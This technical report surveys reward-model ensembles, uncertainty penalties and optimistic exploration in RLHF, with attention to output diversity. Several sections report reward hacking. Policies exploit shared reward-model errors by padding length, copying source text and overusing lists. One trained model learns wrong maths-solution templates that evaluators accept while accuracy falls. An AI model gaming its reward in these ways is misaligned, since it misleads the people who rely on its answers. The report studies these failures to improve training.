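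By assumption, the true reward ignores those dimensions, so in this setting a quality missing from typical responses cannot make an answer better. The theorem therefore supports the claim that caution removes exploits, but it has no bearing on whether caution also removes originality.

### Weight averaging removes the signal

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which average the weights of several reward models to form a single model. Unlike an ensemble, this leaves no disagreement between models to penalize. According to Yang and colleagues, WARM relies on linear mode connectivity, which lets separately fine-tuned networks be combined without a large loss of accuracy, and it outperforms ordinary ensembles with fewer computational resources.

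If the reward models in an ensemble differ only in their scoring layers, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean of their scores. If the weight on a feature is 1 in one model and 3 in another, a response with a feature value of 2 scores 2 and 6. The merged model has a weight of 2 and scores it 4. Two models that both scored it 4 would give the same merged score, so the first pair's disagreement can't be recovered from that score. If the models also differ in deeper layers, the merged score only approximates the mean.

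Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about uncertainty to gain robustness. WARM should therefore affect diversity much as the mean rule does, and it does not penalize unusual answers on which the members disagree. Developers who want a penalty could still add a Bayesian layer or the caution predictor to the merged network, since each needs only one reward model.

### Which penalty falls on a rare but good answer

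Three good but rare responses to "Write a poem about the sea" separate the methods.

The first is a haiku. The preference data contain many haiku, but the policy almost always writes rhymed verse. Posterior variance and ensemble disagreement should both be low, because the data show how readers judge haiku. Caution is likely to penalize the haiku, because its predictor learns from the policy's own samples.

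The second poem delights half of its readers and annoys the rest. Because the data contain many poems like it, posterior variance is again low, and ensemble members should agree on a middling score. The quantile method, however, estimates a wide spread and lowers the reward. Dorka intends this, to avoid responses that some users would find very poor.

The third is a poem whose lines form the shape of a wave, a form that appears nowhere in the preference data. Disagreement and posterior variance are likely to be high, and caution would penalize the poem too unless the policy often writes such poems. The quantile method may not detect the problem because it extrapolates its estimates for the poem from other responses.

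PURM's penalty depends only on the scores. It is small for any of the three poems that the reward model scores far above the rest, and large for any that gets an average score and spread.

| Estimate | What makes it large | Rare good answers most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Data that leave the members free to differ | Those unlike the preference data |
| Posterior variance | Features that the training comparisons never varied | Those with a quality absent from the comparisons |
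| Quantile spread | Similar responses with very different ratings | Those that divide readers |
| PURM's overlap | A reward distribution like those of other responses | Those the reward model scores as average |
| Caution's prediction error | Features unlike those of the policy's usual responses | Nearly all, if their features are also rare |

Caution therefore applies most directly to Zhai and colleagues' suspicion, which measures something close to rarity. Suppose one answer in ten takes an original approach, and each original answer has a larger prediction error than any ordinary one. Choosing from 16 samples by the penalty alone would select an original answer only if all 16 were original, which has a probability of one in 10¹⁶. Choosing at random would select one 10% of the time.

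Adding the reward model helps only if it strongly favors the original answer. Yu and colleagues scale the reward and the prediction error to the same spread and get the best results with a penalty weight of 0.8. The two weights appear to sum to one, because a penalty weight of 1 leaves out the reward model. If so, an answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation larger would need a reward four standard deviations higher to score equally.

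None of these papers' main experiments measures output diversity. They report gold scores, benchmark accuracy, win rates and the reward model's own scores. The closest evidence is in example responses. Yang and colleagues show a response from a heavily overoptimized policy that repeats a few words such as "quality" and "integrity" until it ends. The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* reports two harmless questions that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model refused to answer but the PURM-trained policy answered normally. If such refusals were common, removing them would raise across-prompt diversity, since refusals tend to be worded alike.

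The tests of caution measured accuracy, so they could not have detected a loss of variety. Each problem has a fixed correct answer, and a selection rule could discard every unusual way of reaching it and still score 100%.

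## Eisenstein and colleagues: ensemble members that share errors

Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble helps only if the members disagree where the reward is wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with ensembles whose members differed more than usual, and used human judgements instead of a gold model's labels. The ensembles gave better outputs than single reward models, but policies trained on them still learned several undesirable behaviours, such as answering in lists, because the members made the same mistakes. The paper measures these behaviours but not diversity.

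### A warning from 2022

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that reward models built from one pretrained network would be too similar for their disagreement to be very informative. They were studying active learning, in which an algorithm picks the comparisons that human annotators will label. If disagreement reflects an ensemble's uncertainty, the comparisons with the most disagreement should be the most useful to label.

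They copied one pretrained network, gave each copy a new random scoring layer, and fine-tuned each copy on a different random half of the selected human comparisons between summaries. To select the comparisons, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 at random and kept the one on which the copies disagreed most, until it had 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules also did no better than random choice.

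To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed to know how wrong each prediction was. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration of the average does not guarantee that disagreement tracks error well.

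A penalty based on such weak estimates would lower the scores of many responses that the reward models judge correctly. Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, and thought ensembles with thousands of members might do well enough. They noted that fine-tuning needs little preference data because it stays close to the pretrained network, but that this also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models separately.

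### Five pretraining runs, 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tried something close to that suggestion. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million parameters (base), 770 million (large) and 3 billion (XL). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of a large web-text collection the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

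Eisenstein and colleagues use these 25 models to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining seed and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from five different pretraining runs.

The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For news, they learned from labelled examples to judge whether one text supports another, and gave a high reward if the article supported the summary.

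On familiar data, the 25 models were nearly equally accurate. At the XL size, they agreed with the human label on 71.4% of Reddit comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different summaries in best-of-n. When two XL models picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

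Models with the same pretraining seed also overrated the same summaries. With 64 samples per post, an XL reward model gave the summaries it picked an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. A fine-tune ensemble would therefore miss part of the overrating. During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed. So disagreement tends to grow as a policy moves away from the training data.

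### Why a minimum needs a common zero point

Separately trained reward models can have different zero points, which can make a variance penalty fall on the wrong response, as described earlier. These differences don't matter when developers average the scores, because they shift every response's average equally, but they can make a minimum or a median meaningless.

Suppose one model scores response A at 1 and response B at −1, while another scores A at −0.5 and B at 0.5. The lowest scores are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so worst-case optimization selects A. Now add 10 to both of the first model's scores. That model still ranks A above B, but the second model now gives the lowest score for both responses, so worst-case optimization selects B. When the models' offsets differ enough, the minimum is always the score from the model with the lowest offset, and the median is always the score from the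 model with the middle offset.

Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a centring term in the reward model's loss, much like the one in *RewardUQ*:

η·(r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))², with η = 0.01

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The term is zero when the two scores add up to zero, so training favours scores of 0.8 and −0.8 over 5.8 and 4.2. Both pairs have a gap of 1.6, so they give the same predicted preference. The news reward models did not need this correction because they learned from absolute labels, which fix the zero point.

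### What the ensembles gained

To measure quality, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a still larger T5 model on the same preference data and used it as an evaluator. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the evaluator scored the new response above one from the starting policy. These are the best-of-n win rates for XL reward models, with 64 samples per Reddit post and 32 per conversation:

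| Rule | Reddit, fine-tune ensemble | Reddit, pretrain ensemble | Assistant, fine-tune ensemble | Assistant, pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single XL reward model had a win rate of 85.3% on Reddit posts and 77.9% on conversations. The pretrain ensemble beat the fine-tune ensemble by 2.7 points on Reddit posts and 1.1 on conversations, with both using the mean. The mean was the best rule in every column. The pessimistic rules were slightly better only with small reward models on Reddit posts. With a base-size pretrain ensemble, for example, the minimum reached 72.7% and the mean 72.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues judge the minimum inferior overall. Their results agree with the best-of-n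 experiments of Coste and colleagues, where averaging also provided most of the gain.

Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. With base-size reward models on the assistant task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. Under the mean rule, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tune ensemble and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble. At the lower KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the fine-tune ensemble's score to 0.24 but cut the pretrain ensemble's to 0.64. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores, so the effect of subtracting the standard deviation is uncertain, but overoptimization clearly remained. It was milder with larger reward models.

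This result is less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic ensembles prevented overoptimization when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and divergence along a single training run.

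The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it might share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, choose the better response. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' outputs to those of single reward models. But in reinforcement learning, its judgments showed a clearer fall in win rates than the fine-tuned evaluator's did as the policy moved away from the starting policy. The fine-tuned evaluator had apparently been overrating some of the same responses as the reward models. This is a reason for caution about any experiment that judges a policy with a model trained on data similar to the reward model's.

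### Habits that the ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then manually compared the trained policies' outputs with the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They picked out five changes and tracked them during training, using pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models.

On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Annotators had not preferred lists: about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were formatted that way. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest stretch of text shared between a summary and its post also doubled. The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, and training greatly amplified both tendencies.

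Training for factual accuracy quickly made news summaries shorter instead of longer, and a smaller fraction of them included numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models gave higher scores to such summaries. That would explain why ensembles helped little on this task and why pretrain ensembles did no better than fine-tune ensembles.

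The policies trained on each member became wordier on Reddit posts and terser on news, as the ensemble's policy did. They were less alike in their use of lists, which made up about half the answers from the ensemble's policy and from the policies trained on three of its five members. If the other two members rewarded lists less, a minimum or a variance penalty might have reduced their use. The paper tracks the five habits only under the mean rule, so it does not test this.

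### Lists and across-prompt diversity

The rise in lists from 8% to 50% of answers doesn't by itself show that across-prompt diversity fell. It should lower diversity by making answers to unrelated questions look more alike, but it also makes the mix of formats more even. If every answer is either a list or prose, the entropy of that mix rises from 0.28 to 0.69 nats.

The result changes if prose comes in many forms. Suppose that answers that are not lists divide equally among twenty hypothetical layouts, such as a single sentence, a short story or a question back to the user. Two answers to different prompts then have the same layout about 5% of the time if 8% of answers are lists, and about 26% of the time if 50% are. The result therefore depends on how finely one divides the formats. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the answer formats as formulaic, which suggests a real loss of diversity,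 but measuring it would require comparing whole answers.

Copying from the post probably reduces per-prompt diversity, because repeated summaries of one post are more likely to contain the same sentences. It may not reduce across-prompt diversity at all, because summaries copied from different posts differ as much as the posts do. Omitting numbers could make news summaries more alike, since "A former footballer has appeared in court" would fit many articles, while a summary with the defendant's age and the years of the alleged offences fits only one. Nobody measured either effect in these experiments.

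### Why the members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures by citing earlier research on ensembles in general. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the choice between two answers is close, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into such a region, where all the reward models are wrong in the same way.

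For example, suppose three reward models score summaries only by length. Preferred summaries in the data are slightly longer than rejected ones, so all three learn to reward length. They give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each unit of extra length, where one unit is the typical gap in the data. For a summary that is 20 units longer, the scores are 18, 20 and 22. The models disagree more than they do on ordinary summaries, but even the lowest score is far above that of any ordinary summary. Subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves 18.7. With this penalty, extra length raises the score until a summary is 150 units longer, and under the minimum rule it always raises the score. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, described earlier, the policy trained with a variance penalty also moved towards the longest responses it could produce.

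This is evidence against the worry that Zhai and colleagues raised about good unusual answers. That worry assumes the ensemble's members disagree about unfamiliar answers, but every member gave high scores to long copied summaries that were very unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue methods that measure distance from the data directly.

Whether an unusual answer is penalized probably depends on what makes it unusual. If it extends a trend in the data, as extra length does, the members are likely to agree. If it has a quality that the comparisons never varied, such as wordplay, the members must rely on what they learned before fine-tuning. Members with the same pretrained network should then score it similarly, while separately pretrained members may differ. Pretrain ensembles, which are better at catching exploits, may therefore also penalize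 original answers more, though the paper does not test this inference.

Shared errors can also suppress a good unusual answer without a pessimism penalty. If all five reward models underrate an inventive story by a similar amount, the variance of their scores is small. The policy avoids the story because its mean reward is low, so removing pessimism would not make the policy favor it.

#### What scores alone can reveal

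Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can find shared errors from the ensemble's scores alone. If five models all score a response at 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every model overrating it by 3. More generally, raising each response's true quality by any amount and lowering every model's error on it by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. To detect shared errors, researchers need information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or checkable answers.

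Their formulas also show why low disagreement can be a bad sign. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, and that all these parts are independent. For J models:

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

With five models, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the mean score has an error variance of 1.02 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1.1, each model is equally inaccurate, but the error variance of the mean falls to 0.22 and the disagreement rises to 0.88. The second ensemble is much more accurate, but it would receive the larger penalty because its members disagree more.

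*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem that explains why ensembles reduce reward hacking. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, for example different training runs. Under that assumption, averaging more of them removes the errors that vary from run to run. But the average approaches the centre of the distribution, so if every run learns to give long answers higher scores, the average will too.

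### Do different model families make different mistakes?

Eisenstein and colleagues used the same architecture and text collection for all five pretraining runs. Reward models built on language models from different companies should differ more, and recent studies have examined whether they make different mistakes. Most focus on LLM judges, which are language models prompted to judge whether a response is good or which of two is better. These studies measure errors on fixed test sets, without training a policy that could exploit the errors.

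#### How many independent judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges by giving each of five open models two different prompts. They compared the judges' choices with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of responses, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·average correlation)

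For ten judges, this gives about 3.5. The figure describes how much averaging reduces the random variation in the error rate. It doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

Changing the random seed did little to make the judges' errors independent. Two judges built from the same Qwen model with different training seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the same formula, five judges with a correlation of 0.37 are equivalent to about two independent judges, and five with a correlation of 0.24 are equivalent to about 2.6, so using different models is modestly better than using different seeds.

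The most capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of the pairs. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 when the two models came from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was 0.07.

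Mixing strong and weak judges therefore gave more independent evidence but not the best decisions. A bank of eleven judges, the six leading models and five open ones, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Adding members that are often wrong can thus make an ensemble more diverse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often for accurate models, as in Hossain and colleagues' results, but also for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so developer and architecture may matter in some settings and not in others.

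Some of this agreement may not be error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with "decision models", another kind of automated judge, from two vendors. Their errors were correlated too, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The paper lists shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes, but also unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters. When raters are split, several judges can be marked wrong together because they all side with the minority.

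#### Errors from pretraining and errors from preference data

The effect of mixing model families in an ensemble of reward models should depend on where the errors come from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models using word lists from psychology. Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about ability and getting ahead (agency), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and getting along (communion). The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning process were identical. If an ensemble combined the two families, this kind of bias would show up as disagreement between its members.

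Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found a bias that did not depend on the model family. They trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences between answers to legal questions, then compared how the models rated each answer with and without a short phrase added at the start. A reward model based on Llama 2 preferred the version beginning "I am a woman" to the unchanged answer about 99% of the time. Reward models built on seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, all showed strong preferences between versions that differed only in such phrases. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the preference data. The averages for these models measure only the size of the bias, so the seven may not all favour the same phrase.

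Changing the family should therefore help with mistakes inherited from pretraining and do much less for mistakes in a shared set of preferences. The length and copying habits in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments seem to come from the preference data, which already favored them slightly. The list habit doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because the data contained no preference for lists and separately pretrained models still came to reward them.

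There is little direct evidence on ensembles that mix different families of reward models. In *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for text and images, adding a text-only model with a different base to an ensemble raised accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. The new member had trained only on text, so it may just have been better at text. The test also didn't include training a policy. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on school maths problems, choosing among 32 attempts from a small model. On average, all five together selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did. Combining scores by taking the minimum or penalising uncertainty did not do detectably better than taking the mean. Because only 3% of the small model's attempts were correct, the test could easily have missed a real difference between these methods.

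#### Training a policy against four families

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems without using the correct answers. Four evaluators read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". The evaluators were the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

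Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model had learned templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts had seen similar text in their single-evaluator run, including empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion and repeated statements of the final answer.

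This reward is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. A single evaluator could therefore have blocked a template by giving "Yes" a low enough probability. Outside information did help. In a run with a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, and accuracy no longer collapsed.

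They observed that the solutions became formulaic, which suggests that diversity across prompts fell, though they did not measure it. In this case, mixing families also did not prevent the policy from settling on a few templates.

#### How a mixed ensemble could narrow outputs

If developers mixed families and penalized disagreement, the policy could lose variety for a different reason. Suppose a Llama-based reward model scores an assertive answer at 2 and a warm one at 0, a Gemma-based model does the reverse, and both score a neutral answer at 1. All three answers have the same mean reward, so if the reference policy gives them equally often, training on the mean keeps them equally common. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the assertive and warm answers get 0 and the neutral one gets 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy then gives the neutral answer 79% of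 the time and each of the others 11%.

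## Optimistic bonuses in online preference training: do they widen what the model says?

In most of the experiments described so far, developers collected preferences once and then trained a policy against fixed reward models. In online preference training, they keep collecting preferences as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt, a person or an automated judge picks the best one, and developers retrain the policy on the new comparisons, often after updating a reward model. As with the slot machines described earlier, further feedback exposes overrated responses, but the policy may never produce the underrated ones.

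Optimistic methods steer the policy, or the choice of comparisons, towards responses whose reward is uncertain or that the policy has seldom tried. Researchers often describe the effect as diversity, which could mean variety in the responses judges compare during training or in the finished model's answers, and a method can increase one without the other.

### Using disagreement to choose comparisons

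The simplest way to use reward uncertainty leaves the language model alone and changes only which responses the judge compares. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm chose two of them for a simulated judge, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The reward ensemble consisted of ten small networks that all read Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response, and it learned from the judge's choices after every 32 prompts. They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

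- **Passive exploration** takes two of Gemini Nano's responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the ensemble members disagree most about the judge's likely choice.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws an ensemble member at random and takes its favourite response, then keeps drawing members until one has a different favourite.

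Suppose an ensemble has two members, which score four responses as follows:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | −4 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −4 |

Infomax sends C and D to the judge because the two members disagree more about that pair than about A and B. One member gives C a 5% chance of beating D and the other gives it 95%, while they give A a 73% and a 27% chance of beating B. But both members rate C and D far below A and B, so the judge's choice between C and D won't help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling sends A and B instead.

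Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, the best of the four methods. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured performance by how often the simulated judge preferred the highest-scoring of 100 Gemini Nano responses to an ordinary one. Gemini Nano never changed, so the experiment can't show how exploration affects the variety of a trained model's outputs.

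Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also trained the language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a 100-member ensemble chose the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. This infomax rule worked well here, possibly because the candidates came from an improving policy, so fewer comparisons went to plainly bad responses. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 with ordinary offline RLHF. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extrapolating fitted curves well beyond the data.

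### Varied comparisons, one final answer

The pairs that the ensemble chose differed in meaning. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." For a question about why a 1933 American order restricted gold ownership, the lowest-variance pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the responses in the highest-variance pair supported the same conclusion with quite different reasoning. These examples come from the reward model before any training, but they illustrate why the rule gets more information from each comparison.

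During training, the Gemma model chose each token at random from its five most likely options. For the final test, Asghari and colleagues had it always choose the most likely token, which gives exactly one answer per prompt. The win rate from that test therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's variety survived training.

Their KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights, whereas the usual penalty keeps it close to the original reference policy. The running average slows each change but does not hold the policy near its original spread of responses, so a small loss of variety in each round could add up. They report no measurement of this effect.

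Even a bonus that acts directly on the policy may be gone by the end of training. Suppose a prompt has an ordinary answer, which the reference policy gives 90% of the time, and an unusual answer, which it gives 10% of the time. The ordinary answer has a known reward of 1. The unusual one has an estimated reward of 0 with a variance of 4, and β is 1. The optimistic effective reward derived earlier adds half the variance to the mean, so the unusual answer has an effective reward of 2 and makes up 23% of the policy's outputs. The judge therefore sees it often, and after many comparisons the variance and the bonus are close to zero. If the unusual answer's true reward is 2, it keeps its 23% share. If its true reward is 0, its share falls to 4%, which is lower than in the reference policy.

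In both cases the final shares are those the KL-penalized objective gives for the true rewards. A policy trained without the bonus would eventually reach them too, as long as it kept producing the unusual answer occasionally. So a bonus that fades can make the finished model more varied only by uncovering good answers that training would otherwise have missed.

### What passive sampling costs

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive sampling can miss a great deal in the worst case. They study online DPO, which retrains the policy in each round with the DPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. Their example is a prompt with only two possible responses and a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. With some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best value of the objective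 for this many rounds:

T = ½·exp(1/(8β))

On the proof's reward scale, T is about 6 when β is 0.05, about 134,000 when β is 0.01 and about 36 billion when β is 0.005. T grows because the judge may never see the better response if the policy almost never gives it. The theorem therefore rules out almost nothing at β = 0.05, but at very small β it rules out any practical amount of training. The paper focuses mainly on small β, because a policy can then move far from its reference policy and produce something new.

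The choice of opponent also affects how many comparisons online training needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that the known guarantees for online methods, passive or optimistic, require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Bradley–Terry probabilities flatten out when one response is much better than the other. Suppose a judge compares each of two new responses with a weak response from the reference policy. If the new responses lead by 5 and 6 reward points, they win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling them apart takes a very large number of comparisons. Against an opponent as good as the weaker of the two, they would win 50% and 73% of the time, so telling them apart would take far fewer comparisons.

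XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, draws one response in every pair from the original reference policy, so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues instead draw that response from a policy that they periodically update to the latest version, and base the bonus on the predicted chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Their bound then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. They expect the problem to be worst for questions with a single correct answer. Open-ended prompts, where many answers are about equally good, should have a smaller range of rewards, so the problem probably matters less for the tasks where people most want variety.

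Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, offer some evidence that a bonus may not be needed. They prove that an optimistic algorithm's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/β. In their simulations, though, sampling from the best policy under the current reward estimate, with no bonus, was also competitive. They explain that a penalty for leaving the reference policy makes the best policy random, so it explores to some extent by itself. But the simulations had only ten fixed responses per prompt. A language model has an enormous number, and the one worth finding may have a tiny probability, so sampling without a bonus probably did better in this test than it would in practice.

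### Optimism without an ensemble

Keeping an ensemble of reward models up to date throughout training is expensive. Three methods from 2024 add optimism without estimating uncertainty at all. Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons about equally well, and the idea is to prefer one that promises a high reward somewhere:

maximize over r: −L(r) + α·max over π: {E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)}, with y drawn from π(·|x)

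L is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons so far, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The comparisons constrain the rewards of responses similar to those the judge has seen. The reward function can assign high rewards to other responses, which leads the policy to try them, and the judge's verdicts then correct the reward function.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) use this construction in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), with a sign that developers can switch. A plus gives optimism for online training, and a minus gives pessimism for training on a fixed set of preferences.

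Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, turn the construction into a loss for the policy alone. They first change the inner term so that it counts how far the policy's average reward exceeds that of the reference policy. As in DPO, they then express the reward through the policy, as β·log(π/π_ref). Most of the bonus cancels, which leaves:

loss = DPO loss + α·β·E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref(·|x)

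The extra term lowers the loss when the policy becomes less likely to write what the reference policy typically writes. Zhang and colleagues call the method SELM. XPO adds the same term with a different coefficient, and Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to online DPO.

SELM trains in three rounds. In each, the model writes a new response to every prompt, and a small reward model ranks it against two existing responses. The best and worst of the three form the training pair, and the updated model becomes the reference for the next round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses to general instructions, SELM's win rates were 16.24 and 11.75 percentage points higher than those of its two starting models. Ordinary DPO would have provided part of that gain, but SELM also won direct comparisons with an iterative form of DPO. In a preliminary experiment,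 XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data. These results don't show whether the outputs became more varied.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the bonus matters less as training continues, because more feedback increases the penalty for departing from the best fit until the DPO loss dominates. But the practical algorithm trains on a new third of the data in each round and keeps α the same, so nothing in its loss shrinks the bonus. No later round corrects the last round's effect on the policy. Unlike the variance bonus in the earlier example, this one could therefore directly change the spread of the finished model's outputs.

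### Why the original bonus does nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the original construction, before SELM's change, has no effect on the policy. The proof is short:

1. For any reward r, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Substituting it into the inner maximum gives β·log E[exp(r/β)], with responses drawn from the reference policy.
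2. As in DPO, write the reward as r = β·log(π/π_ref).
3. The average inside the logarithm becomes the average of π/π_ref over the reference policy. This is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1.
4. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus vanishes and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

A numerical example also shows that a reward function can increase the bonus without changing the best policy. Suppose a reference policy gives two responses 90% and 10% of the time, their rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 1. The bonus is 1.16. Adding 10 to both rewards raises it to 11.16, but the predicted preferences and the best policy stay the same. Adding larger constants can raise the bonus without limit and still not affect what the policy writes. SELM prevents this by subtracting the reference policy's average reward, and VPO does so by assuming a set of responses whose average reward is zero.

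This report uses the reverse KL divergence as its KL penalty throughout. Li and colleagues also consider other measures of distance from the reference policy, of the form E[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex and the expectation is over the reference policy. The bonus then becomes, up to constants, the average of h(t) = t·f′(t) − f(t), where t = π/π_ref. For reverse KL, h(t) is t, whose average is always 1. For forward KL, which reverses the roles of the two policies, h(t) is log t plus a constant.

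The policy's probabilities must sum to one, which limits how far it can raise the average of log t. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another doesn't change the bonus, so t must be the same for every response. It must then be 1, which means the policy equals the reference policy. For the same two responses, the average of log t is 0 when the policy matches the reference policy's shares of 90% and 10%, and −0.37 when it gives both equally often. Under forward KL, the exploration bonus therefore discourages exploration, as it does under the Hellinger distance and several other measures.

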